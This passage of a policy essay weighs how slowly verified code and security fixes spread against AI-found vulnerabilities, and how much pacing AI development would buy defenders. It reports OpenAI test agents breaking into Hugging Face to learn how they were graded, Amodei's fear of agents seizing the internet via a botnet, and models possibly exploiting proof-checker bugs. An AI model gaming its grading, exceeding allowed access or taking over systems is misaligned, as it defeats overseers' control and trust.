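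The October patch was also incomplete. On 19 November the developers released new versions that fixed 17 flaws, seven of them critical, including one that let attackers bypass the first patch (PeRu, *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu*). The release was also due to fix a flaw that had become public two days after the October patch (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Attackers therefore had nearly four weeks to study that flaw while no official fix existed, and operators who had updated promptly in October had to update all their servers again.

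## How long have verified code and other security improvements taken to spread?

Adopting verified software usually means replacing a working component, whereas an operator who patched PHP twice in a month kept the same program. Before AI could write proofs, replacing the component often took longer than writing the proof.

### Four pieces of verified software

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates the correctness proof of the seL4 microkernel to 2009. The kernel's Australian developers released the code to the public in 2014. DARPA, the American military's research agency, then paid for a trial in which Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. Hired hackers who already controlled one part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls. The first mass-market use seems to have come in about 2024, some 15 years after the proof, when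 the Chinese carmaker Nio began building seL4 into its electric cars. The kernel is still rare outside a few safety-critical products.

The proof of CompCert, the verified C compiler, dates from 2005. A German company, AbsInt, began selling the compiler in 2015, and by 2018 an engine maker had qualified it for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that one of the most popular surveys of programmers doesn't list CompCert as an option. Part of the reason is that programs compiled with it can run more slowly, because it leaves out some aggressive optimisations that other compilers use but nobody has verified. A company that builds controls for a nuclear plant may accept slower programs, but the maker of a phone app probably won't.

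The miTLS library did worse, and few people use it. It implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections between a browser and a website. Researchers published the first verified version in 2013 and worked on the project for about ten years. Most programs that need TLS call an unverified library named OpenSSL. The functions that programs call in miTLS differ from those in OpenSSL, so anyone who wanted to switch would have to rewrite part of their own program.

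While engineers were drafting version 1.3 of the TLS protocol, formal analysis helped to find an attack that would have let a stranger impersonate a user. The designers corrected the draft before publishing the standard in 2018. Everyone who has used TLS 1.3 since then has benefited, although hardly any of them run verified code.

HACL\*, a library of verified encryption routines, reached Firefox quickly. Its developers presented it in 2017, and Mozilla shipped one of its routines in Firefox 57 that November. Even this small change met resistance, because a tool had generated the code and its style didn't match the rest of Firefox. But the routine took the same inputs and gave the same outputs as the one it replaced, and Mozilla could send it to users in an ordinary update. Adoption took longer in the Python programming language. A HACL\* developer proposed the library to Python's maintainers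 in November 2022, and they took about two and a half years to finish replacing the language's standard hashing routines, which compute short fingerprints of data, with HACL\* code.

Four cases are a small sample, and they may exaggerate the delay. When a proof took many person-years, there were few verified products to choose from, and hardly any programmers knew how to maintain one. AI agents can now rewrite verified code to fit an existing interface and repair its proofs after a change. This ability would have removed the main obstacle to adopting miTLS. It would have helped seL4 less, because car and aircraft makers have to redesign and test a whole system around a new kernel.

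### Improvements that needed no proofs

Security improvements that don't require proofs can also spread slowly. The browser company Netscape introduced encrypted web pages in 1994, but Firefox users didn't load half of their pages over encrypted connections until about January 2017, more than 22 years later. Most of the remaining growth took a few years. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, had begun giving website owners the necessary certificates free and renewing them automatically at the end of 2015, and Google's Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites "not secure" in 2018. By Google's figures, the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome reached 95% to 99% in about 2020 and has hardly changed since.

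A supplier can make a system safer without replacing its old code, as Google did with Android. Memory errors, such as the buffer overflow that Claude found in libexpat, caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. Google started writing new code in languages that prevent such errors, mainly Rust, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. The share fell to 35% in 2022 and 24% in 2024, a figure that Google (2024) extrapolated from nine months of data. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

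These percentages understate the change, because the total shrinks as memory flaws disappear. In 2019 there were 76 memory flaws for every 24 of other kinds, a ratio of about 3.2. Six years later, at 20%, there were 20 for every 80, a ratio of 0.25. Memory flaws had become about 13 times rarer relative to other flaws. Much of the old code remained, but its flaws become fewer as people find and fix them.

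Rust gives programmers much of the benefit of formal verification without requiring them to write proofs. Its compiler rejects programs that break certain rules, and researchers have proved that these rules prevent memory errors, although nobody has verified the compiler itself. Vander Stoep estimates one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of its C and C++. This comparison slightly overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had less time to find flaws in newer code. Google's programmers also spent 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust and had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. Even so, the amount of new Rust code only slightly exceeded that of new C++ in 2025, and people whose phones no longer get updates don't benefit from Android's improvements.

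A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and the other methods that most systems use to agree on keys and sign data, and governments expect replacing these methods to take more than a decade. The American standards agency, NIST, began its search for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Its November 2024 draft timetable would forbid the vulnerable methods after 2035. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set deadlines for organisations to identify by 2028 what they need to replace, finish the most urgent replacements by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035.

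Browsers moved much faster. Chrome turned on quantum-resistant key agreement for desktop users in April 2024, and by October 2025 it protected more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare's network. A few companies control the main browsers and the largest networks, so they could make the change without asking website owners or visitors. Websites still prove their identity with the old kind of signature, which takes longer to replace because many more organisations have to act.

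Organisations may have to redo some of that work. Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* reports that Anthropic has broken lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the three new standards. Anthropic says the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems. But if someone turned them into a usable attack, the organisations that followed the official timetable most promptly would have to replace their new encryption too.

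Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, shows how long a software flaw can persist after a fix exists. It was in Log4j, a free library that programs use to record events, and it let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. The security company Tenable found the flaw on 10% of the machines and programs it scanned that month and on 2.5% by October 2022, when 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable system. The American government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer, partly because Log4j is built into other companies' products and many owners don't know they have it. In 2025 about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to the software company Sonatype.

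### The durations compared

The table counts years from the starting point in the second column. A dash means that no reliable figure exists.

| Improvement | Starting point | First large deployment | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof, 2009 | Electric cars, about 2024 | Not reached | Not reached |
| CompCert | Proof, 2005 | None; nuclear generators by 2018 | Not reached | Not reached |
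| miTLS | First verified version, 2013 | None | Not reached | Not reached |
| HACL\* routine in Firefox | Publication, 2017 | Firefox 57, November 2017 | Under 1, among Firefox users | – |
| Encrypted web pages | Invention, 1994 | Online shops, 1990s | About 22 | About 25 |
| Encrypted web pages | Free certificates, end of 2015 | – | About 1 | About 4 |
| Rust in Android | Little new Rust code, 2020 | Android, from 2021 | 4 to 5, of new Rust and C++ code | Not reached |
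| Quantum-resistant key agreement on the web | On by default in Chrome, April 2024 | Chrome, April 2024 | About 1.5, of Cloudflare's human traffic | – |
| Quantum-resistant cryptography everywhere | Standards, August 2024 | – | – | Official deadline of about 11 for completion |
| Log4Shell fix | Patch, December 2021 | December 2021 | Under 1, of vulnerable systems | – |

In the fast cases, a single supplier usually controlled the software and could update it automatically, so Mozilla and Google didn't have to persuade their users to do anything. Encrypted web pages are a partial exception because millions of site owners had to act, but Let's Encrypt had made this almost effortless, and the browser companies could embarrass owners who didn't. The slow cases needed decisions from many people, who each had to spend money or effort and often couldn't tell whether they had the vulnerable component.

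The web figures also measure traffic rather than machines. A few enormous sites account for much of what people load, and their owners employ large security teams. Even if 95% of page loads are encrypted, the share of the world's servers that use encryption may be far smaller, and the figure excludes devices that nobody uses for browsing, such as infusion pumps. Adoption by traffic therefore suggests too short a rollout time, R, for hospitals and power companies.

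### Operators of critical infrastructure in 2026

Software in critical infrastructure sometimes goes unpatched for years or decades, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper explains that a water plant or power station may have to run without interruption, its software vendor may have gone out of business, or its other equipment may work only with the old version. Google updates Chrome often, so it avoids this problem.

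The number of systems needing protection may also grow while a security improvement is being rolled out. Nicole (2026), in *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity lags AI adoption, EY says*, reports a warning from two EY consultants that energy and manufacturing companies are connecting decades-old plants to modern networks faster than they secure them. This is weak evidence of how large the gap is, because EY sells security advice and the consultants were speaking at a security company's conference.

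In November 2026 several large American systems failed within days of each other. On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded aircraft nationwide for more than four hours after a telecommunications fault disrupted radio and radar. Airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights that day. According to Edwards (2026), in *FAA ground stop has exposed just how vulnerable US is to sabotage*, officials blamed routine maintenance and saw no sign of an attack. Four days later they had found no common cause for the ground stop and the outages at Microsoft and the banks.

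By early December, the Council on Foreign Relations had offered a more specific explanation, attributing many of the month's outages to companies and agencies patching flaws that AI had discovered. This fits the warnings from former security officials in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can itself cause downtime. If this explanation is right, operators face a harder choice than the patching figures show. Installing an untested fix may stop the service it was meant to protect, so operators who saw 12,000 flights cancelled will probably want to test for longer next time.

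The same events also give some support to optimists. Large organisations were finding and fixing flaws before criminals used them, and they quickly repaired most of the damage from bad patches. By some measures, ransomware and other destructive attacks have declined in recent months, even as AI has exposed more flaws. But smaller organisations and many government agencies lack the staff to keep up. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expected that operators would not patch all the old banking and airline systems in time, and that "a few years of constant hacks" might follow before continuous patching and verification became normal. The autumn's figures don't show constant hacking yet, but a few months is too short to test a forecast about years.

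### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for delays like these in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI, like electricity, to take decades to have large effects. They separate four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and institutions reorganise around them. Each step has its own limits on speed, and faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the other three. American factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

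Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can hurt people. One of their examples is software from the medical records company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. A hospital with that experience has good reason to test the next product slowly.

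Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that making a tool available is different from getting people to use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The essay also mentions air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

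All this supports the premise that protection spreads slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also challenges the fear of dangerous AI within a few years. They think AI's risks, like its benefits, come from its use in the world. An AI system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before people trusted it with important ones, and people would notice most failures along the way. If they are right, slow institutions delay the danger as well as the defence, and even a ten-year rollout of defences could finish in time.

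They also expect AI to help defenders, who can use it to search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. They want the main defences against misuse to be in the systems that attackers target, because a model writing an email often can't distinguish advertising from fraud. Someone who accepts their whole view would therefore still want to harden hospitals and power grids, but would see no need to hurry.

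The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, but the most aggressive ones set the pace. While hospitals were deliberating about official prediction tools, 76% of doctors in one survey were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The project's researchers, who forecast rapid progress, care most about early use by AI labs, governments and armed forces. The labs don't need a regulator's approval to use their own models, and nobody is better at using them.

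A simple calculation shows how slow adoption and early danger can go together. Suppose each of 100 organisations independently adopts a new technology after a random wait that averages five years, with the same chance of adopting in every month that it hasn't yet done so. The share that has adopted it after t years is then about

1 − e^(−t/5).

Suppose 100 organisations adopt a new technology independently, each with the same constant chance of adopting it at any time and an average wait of five years. Half of them will have adopted it after about 3.5 years and 90% after about 11.5 years, but the first is expected to adopt it after about 18 days. If harm requires one reckless user and protection requires nearly everyone, the same slow process produces the harm in weeks and the protection in about a decade. Real organisations influence one another, so the gap between the first adopter and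 the last matters more than the exact figures.

The real disagreement is over the calculation's assumption that one early user can do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the evidence about doctors because such surveys count harmless uses, like typing up dictated notes. In another survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their guide that even AI that improves its own design couldn't remove the obstacles outside the lab, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement is achieved.

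Events in 2026 have weakened Kapoor and Narayanan's position on one point. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded, although no hospital or bank had adopted them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They also say they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks.

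Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that much of their view has held up. The agents were bad at hiding their actions, and the public learned of their behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as evidence that danger will grow gradually and that people will have time to respond. A hospital that needs five years to replace its pumps would need a warning about five years before the danger arrives.

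## How much time does defence need, and could slower AI development supply it?

Few defenders will get five years of warning. With most new AI capabilities, they have had a few months before attackers caught up. A simple model shows how much longer each delay leaves systems exposed. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured all the delays for any one piece of software.

### A model of exposure

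Suppose that in month 0 a lab has an AI model that can exploit a certain kind of flaw. As before, A is the attack lag, P the production lag and R the rollout time, now counted in months. Hospitals install the fix at an even rate during the rollout. A hospital that installs the fix u months after it is ready is protected from month P + u. It is exposed for P + u − A months, or not at all if it installed the fix before attackers were ready.

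The difference A − P is the defenders' head start. When attacks begin, the share of hospitals that still lack the fix is (R − (A − P)) / R. Those hospitals go on waiting for another (R − (A − P)) / 2 months on average. Multiplying the two gives

average exposure = (R − (A − P))² / 2R.

The formula holds if attackers start after the fix is ready but before the rollout is finished (P ≤ A ≤ P + R).

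Suppose the attack lag is six months, the fix is ready after three months and the rollout takes five years. A six-month lag is within the range that testers have measured for open-weight models. When attacks begin, 57 of every 60 hospitals lack the fix, and they wait another 28.5 months for it on average. Including the hospitals that already have the fix, the average wait is about 27 months. The table shows the effect of changing one delay at a time.

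| Case | A (months) | P (months) | R (months) | Average exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 3 | 60 | 27.1 |
| Instant proofs | 6 | 0 | 60 | 24.3 |
| Attack lag doubled | 12 | 3 | 60 | 21.7 |
| One-year rollout | 6 | 3 | 12 | 3.4 |

Cutting a month from the proof time, P, brings every hospital's protection forward by a month, while cutting a month from the rollout time, R, brings it forward by only half a month on average. But only three months of P are left to cut, compared with 60 months of R.

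Cheaper proofs made a bigger difference when proofs were slow. If a proof takes two years, attackers are ready first, and every hospital is exposed for P − A months before the rollout even starts. The average exposure is then

(P − A) + R/2 = 18 + 30 = 48 months.

Cutting the time for a proof from two years to three months saves 21 months of exposure, but any further speedup would save less than three more.

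### What the model leaves out

The model weights every system equally, though some matter far more than others. Suppose a tenth of the systems account for half of the danger, and their operators all install the fix within six months. Their average exposure is then less than a month. If everyone else still takes up to five years, the average weighted by danger is about 14 months, or half the original figure. The large web hosting companies that got PHP's patch early are examples of such operators.

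Real adoption also tends to follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then slowing down again. If the curve is symmetrical and takes the same 60 months, the average exposure is still 27 months. A long tail of late adopters increases exposure more. If each hospital waits a random time that averages five years, as in the earlier example of 100 organisations, the average exposure is about 57 months, because the average wait is twice as long and some hospitals take decades.

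Exposure also doesn't always lead to harm, because criminals don't attack every weak hospital and a firewall rule can protect some of them before they install the fix. But a published fix can help attackers find the flaw, so a faster fix may also shorten the attack lag. None of this changes the main result that saving a few weeks on the proof makes little difference to operators whose rollout takes years.

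### Why patches have to be repeated

The model counts a patch and a proof each as one fix. In practice, a patch removes a flaw that somebody has found, and a better AI model may find others. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a scan of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes, and that Mythos Preview later found 271 flaws. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the verification company Galois, argues that this can go on indefinitely, with each stronger model starting another round of patching.

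Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months and reveals a new batch of flaws, with the same delays as before. A hospital takes a year to install each update. Attackers can exploit the first batch from month 6, and the hospital closes it in month 15. But attackers can exploit the second batch from month 12, three months before the hospital has closed the first. This overlap repeats with each new batch, so from month 6 onward the hospital is always vulnerable, even though it installs every patch it receives.

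The same is true of any hospital that takes more than nine months, which is 85% of them with a five-year rollout. The average exposure is 27 months and a new generation comes every six, so the average hospital has between four and five batches of exploitable flaws open at any time. If a new generation came every three months, it would have nine. With a one-year rollout, only a quarter of hospitals would take longer than nine months, and the rest would get at least some time with no known flaw open.

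Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, expects the rounds of patching to end. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes him as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". An elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs Mozilla had seen. This suggests that the new model was finding more flaws of familiar kinds, which might run out, rather than kinds nobody had imagined.

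The jump from 22 bugs to 271 suggests that the flaws were not nearly exhausted, but it covers only two models. A better test would be to have two different models search the same version of a program. Suppose one finds 100 flaws and the other finds 80, with 40 found by both. The second model has then found 40% of the first model's flaws. If it finds about 40% of all flaws, the program has about 200, and both models have missed about 60 of them. The true number is probably higher, because both models will tend to find the easy ones. If the overlap rose towards 100% with each generation, that would support Holley. Even then, Firefox's programmers would keep adding new code with new flaws, and hospitals would still have to install the final patches.

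### What a proof adds

A proof that a library never makes a memory error rules out even the memory errors that no existing model could find, so hospitals need only one rollout for that kind of flaw, however many generations of models follow. Over the first ten years of the example, a hospital that relied on patches would be exposed for about 100 months out of 120 on average. With verified code, it would be exposed to that kind of flaw for 27 months on average. Verified code is harder to install than a patch, but even if its rollout took ten years instead of five, the average exposure would be 57 months.

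Defenders can also start before anyone has found a flaw. Nobody can write a patch for an unknown bug, but people can prove today that a program is free of bugs that only a future model could exploit. P is then negative. If hospitals start installing verified code two years before a dangerous capability appears, and attackers get that capability six months afterwards, the defenders have a head start of 30 months. The average exposure falls to

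(60 − 30)² / 120 = 7.5 months.

This is the best answer to the worry about slow rollout. It lets defenders begin without knowing what the next model will be able to do, though it doesn't shorten the rollout.

The guarantee holds only as long as the specification and the model of the machine are right. The kirancodes.me test of the verified zlib program described earlier ran more than 105 million fuzzing attempts over a weekend and found no memory flaws in the verified code. It did find the overflow in the Lean runtime and a flaw in an unverified part of the program that let an attacker stop the program from working. Stronger attackers will probably also look for ways around the proof.

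The proof checker can fail too. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof in Lean, and both Lean and an independent checker accepted it. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, reports that a researcher traced the disproof three days later to a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. In September the security company Trail of Bits used a Lean bug to produce a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepted. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, according to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

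These bugs weaken the claim that people can safely use proofs from an AI system they don't trust, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit the checker. But they are easier to repair than ordinary software flaws. Once Lean's developers have fixed the bug, anyone can recheck the stored proofs with the new version. Programs whose proofs still pass need no change, so hospitals don't have to install anything.

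### The cost of proving changed code again

Each new version of a program needs its own correctness proof, and programmers change code to add features, support new hardware and fix faults that the specification didn't cover. Galois's description of a proof as "the last patch you need" is therefore true only of code that never changes.

The cost depends on how much of the old proof survives. Suppose a program has a new release every month for five years, and each release changes 5% of the code. If agents have to redo only the proofs for the changed parts, the 60 releases together cost

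60 × 0.05 = 3

times as much as the original proof. If every release means starting again, they cost 60 times as much. Proofs about machine code may be closer to the expensive end, because a small change by a programmer can lead the compiler to rearrange many instructions. Agents are good at repairing broken proofs, which should bring the cost down, but the published projects mostly report the cost of a first proof.

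The time a proof takes can matter more than its cost. Suppose proving a new version takes a month, about as long as Google DeepMind's agents needed for Signal's code. If someone finds an urgent flaw outside the specification, the developers must either release the correction without a proof or hold it back for a month. In the model's starting case, each extra month before release adds 0.95 months to the average exposure. If a program changes every week, a month-long proof would always be several versions out of date.

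Verification therefore suits rarely updated software much better than frequently updated software. A pump whose manufacturer updates its software once a year would need five new proofs over a five-year rollout, and each could be ready long before the next update. A browser with frequent releases needs either very fast proofs or a small core that its programmers rarely change.

### The letter and the waiting period

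If rollout can't be shortened, the remaining option is to delay AI capable of doing great harm. Suppose that AI arrives in month T, and that rollout of verified code to hospitals starts in month P and proceeds steadily over R months. The share of hospitals that have verified code when the AI arrives is (T − P) / R. With T = 24, P = 3 and R = 60, it is 35%. Each extra month of delay raises the share by about 1.7 percentage points.

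On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they wanted to prepare the means and were not yet calling for a slowdown. The letter says that society may need time to develop security measures, among other things, but it gives no length of time and does not by itself add to T.

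After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that the labs might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His reasoning is similar to the argument for waiting until verified software has spread.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and in September called for an actual slowdown. He feared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A five-year rollout of verified code that started when he wrote would have reached 5% to 15% of hospitals in that time. Amodei thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but he wanted to use it mainly to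 make AI systems themselves safer.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a five-part law that includes a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. According to details quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a lab with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. The rule would restrict only capabilities research, so the lab could use the model during the wait to write proofs or find flaws.

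Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial", since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### How much delay the proposals would buy

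A 90-day wait for each new model delays dangerous AI by less than 90 days per model, because researchers keep working with the older models in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect, assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a lab's models. The table converts the median estimates into extra coverage in a five-year rollout. Its last row shows the extra time Amodei hoped for in September, which no specific rule yet provides.

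| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Extra hospitals covered (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 3 to 8 |
| Amodei's extra year or two | – | – | 20 to 40 |

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The effect is so small because the company's other research continues. These estimates are very uncertain, since they depend on how much AI is speeding up research and how long that will last.

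The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler calculation for the 14-day wait. If six more generations of models led to one that nobody could stop, the waits would delay that model by 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is several times Lifland's estimate because Häggström made the deliberately generous assumption that research stops during each wait. Even an 84-day delay would raise coverage by less than five percentage points.

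Six weeks can be enough for an organisation that controls its own software to fix many security flaws. Amodei says the training delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In about half a year, open-source maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The two counts aren't closely comparable, since many of the 18,000 issues may have been trivial, but they fit the earlier pattern of code owners fixing their own software quickly. A short slowdown would therefore improve the labs' own security most and hospitals' security least.

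### Longer delays and redirected effort

Some proposals would give defence more time. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest making labs wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Another of their options would require labs to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside users and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to stop them from passing off ordinary research as safety work.

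Fist and colleagues would tie any slowdown to a threshold. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to cause severe harm. If a lab crossed the threshold, it would have incentives to move people and computing power to other work, such as helping more people use existing AI, making AI research safer or making society more resilient to attacks. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

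Slower AI development might help hospitals by delaying the danger and, if labs redirected effort to defence, by shortening the rollout. In the exposure model, lengthening the attack lag by five months, the top of Lifland's range for the longer wait, cuts the average exposure from 27 months to 22.5. Shortening the rollout by a fifth, from 60 months to 48, cuts it slightly more, to 21. It isn't obvious, though, that redirected effort could shorten the rollout that much. A lab can move its chips to writing proofs within days, but chips don't help much with taking pumps out of service.

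Slowing AI development works best when defenders start early. If hospitals began installing verified code two years before a dangerous capability would otherwise appear, their exposure would average 7.5 months. Delaying the capability by a year would cut that to 2.7 months, and delaying it by two years would cut it to less than a week and a half. A delay is mostly wasted if it comes before anyone has begun the rollout. Slowing development also does nothing about capabilities that anyone can already download, such as GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits.

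### Objections to slowing down

The most direct drawback of slower AI development is that people wait longer for its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, gives such benefits as one reason to reject a complete pause. Fist and colleagues reply that slowing one kind of research need not slow medicine, since a lab could use the same chips and staff for scientific applications. That is plausible for a narrow limit on automated AI research, but less convincing for a long pause if much better models would find cures that today's can't.

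If rivals don't slow down, the effect on defenders depends on how much those rivals rely on the leading labs. If Chinese developers learn mainly by training on American models' answers or stealing American methods, a slower frontier slows them as well, as Lifland and colleagues argue. If they progress independently, they reach each capability on the same date as they would have anyway, while defenders get less warning from the leading labs. Shortening the attack lag from six months to four in the starting case raises the average exposure from 27 months to 29. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. That lead may be long enough for a 90-day wait, but it is too short for a five-year rollout.

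Slowdown rules are also hard to enforce. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) favours preparing several kinds of rule, but warns that limits on computing power are easy to game. Leicht also considers halting progress and resuming later from a worse position a blunder. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that no technology for checking another country's compliance is mature, and that by some counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. They warn that without such technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

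Other critics think the proposals are much too weak. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to the letter's mention of security measures because he considers them futile once AI is seriously improving itself. If he is right, spreading verified code would reduce the harm from today's attackers and the next few generations of models, but would not contain a superhuman one. Such a model could persuade staff to change the pump's settings without touching its verified code.

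Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so no country could do it alone. Verified software might well finish spreading in that time. But Amodei's much milder plan has met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*), and Anthropic has so far committed to 14 days.

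## What could make protection spread faster?

Making labs wait a few weeks or months between models gives a hospital little extra time, so most of the improvement would have to come from faster rollout. Security improvements have spread fastest when one supplier could make the change for everyone, as when Mozilla put verified encryption code into Firefox. Proposals include finding more such cases, giving defenders a longer head start, and providing staff and money to organisations that can't make the change alone.

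### Components that one company can update

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and only when there is a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified code. Its candidates include the compression library zlib and two programs that isolate cloud customers from one another, Firecracker and KVM.

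How fast protection spreads depends on who controls the running copies of a program as well as who controls its code. CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, has a small group of maintainers and a vast number of users. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how AI agents translated its functions into Lean line by line, tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved properties of the translation. A second agent had to approve the work. The agents have finished 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, and the work has led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

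These proofs are about the Lean copies, so they don't guarantee anything about the C code that people run. But even fully proved C code would reach users slowly. As with PHP, millions of people and companies would each have to install the new version, and many run old versions.

Changes spread faster in browsers and messaging apps because their suppliers update them automatically. A whole browser is too large to verify soon, but a supplier can replace one part at a time with verified code, as Mozilla did. A verified compiler helps more slowly because it protects only the programs that developers rebuild with it and redistribute. The best candidates for fast protection are programs that a single company both maintains and runs on its own machines.

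### Firecracker, from proof to running servers

Cloud companies run many customers' programs on the same physical server. They keep customers apart with virtual machines, each of which imitates a separate computer. A flaw in the software that runs these virtual machines might let one customer read another's data. Amazon's Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines of Rust, creates small virtual machines for Lambda and Fargate, services that run customers' code without requiring them to manage a server.

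Amazon would first need a specification. Its main requirement might be that a program inside a virtual machine, whatever it does, can read or change only its own memory and the files and network connections Amazon has assigned to it. To make this precise, engineers would have to list every imitation device the program can use and every effect each device can have on the real server. They would also have to decide whether to cover side channels, which are much harder to rule out.

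Next they would have to decide what the proof may assume. Firecracker relies on KVM, a part of Linux with about 150,000 lines, to keep the memory of different virtual machines separate. If the proof assumes that KVM works, an attacker could still escape through a flaw in KVM. The quadratic formula based on seL4 gives the effort for each:

Firecracker: 20 × (50,000/10,000)² = 500 person-years
KVM: 20 × (150,000/10,000)² = 4,500 person-years

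If AI made the work a hundred times as fast, Firecracker would take five person-years, or six months for ten people. Google DeepMind's agents spent four weeks on Signal's code, which suggests that a gain of this size is possible, though the protocol was unusually well studied. Rust also helps, because its compiler already rules out memory errors in most of the code. But Firecracker does several things at once, which makes proofs harder.

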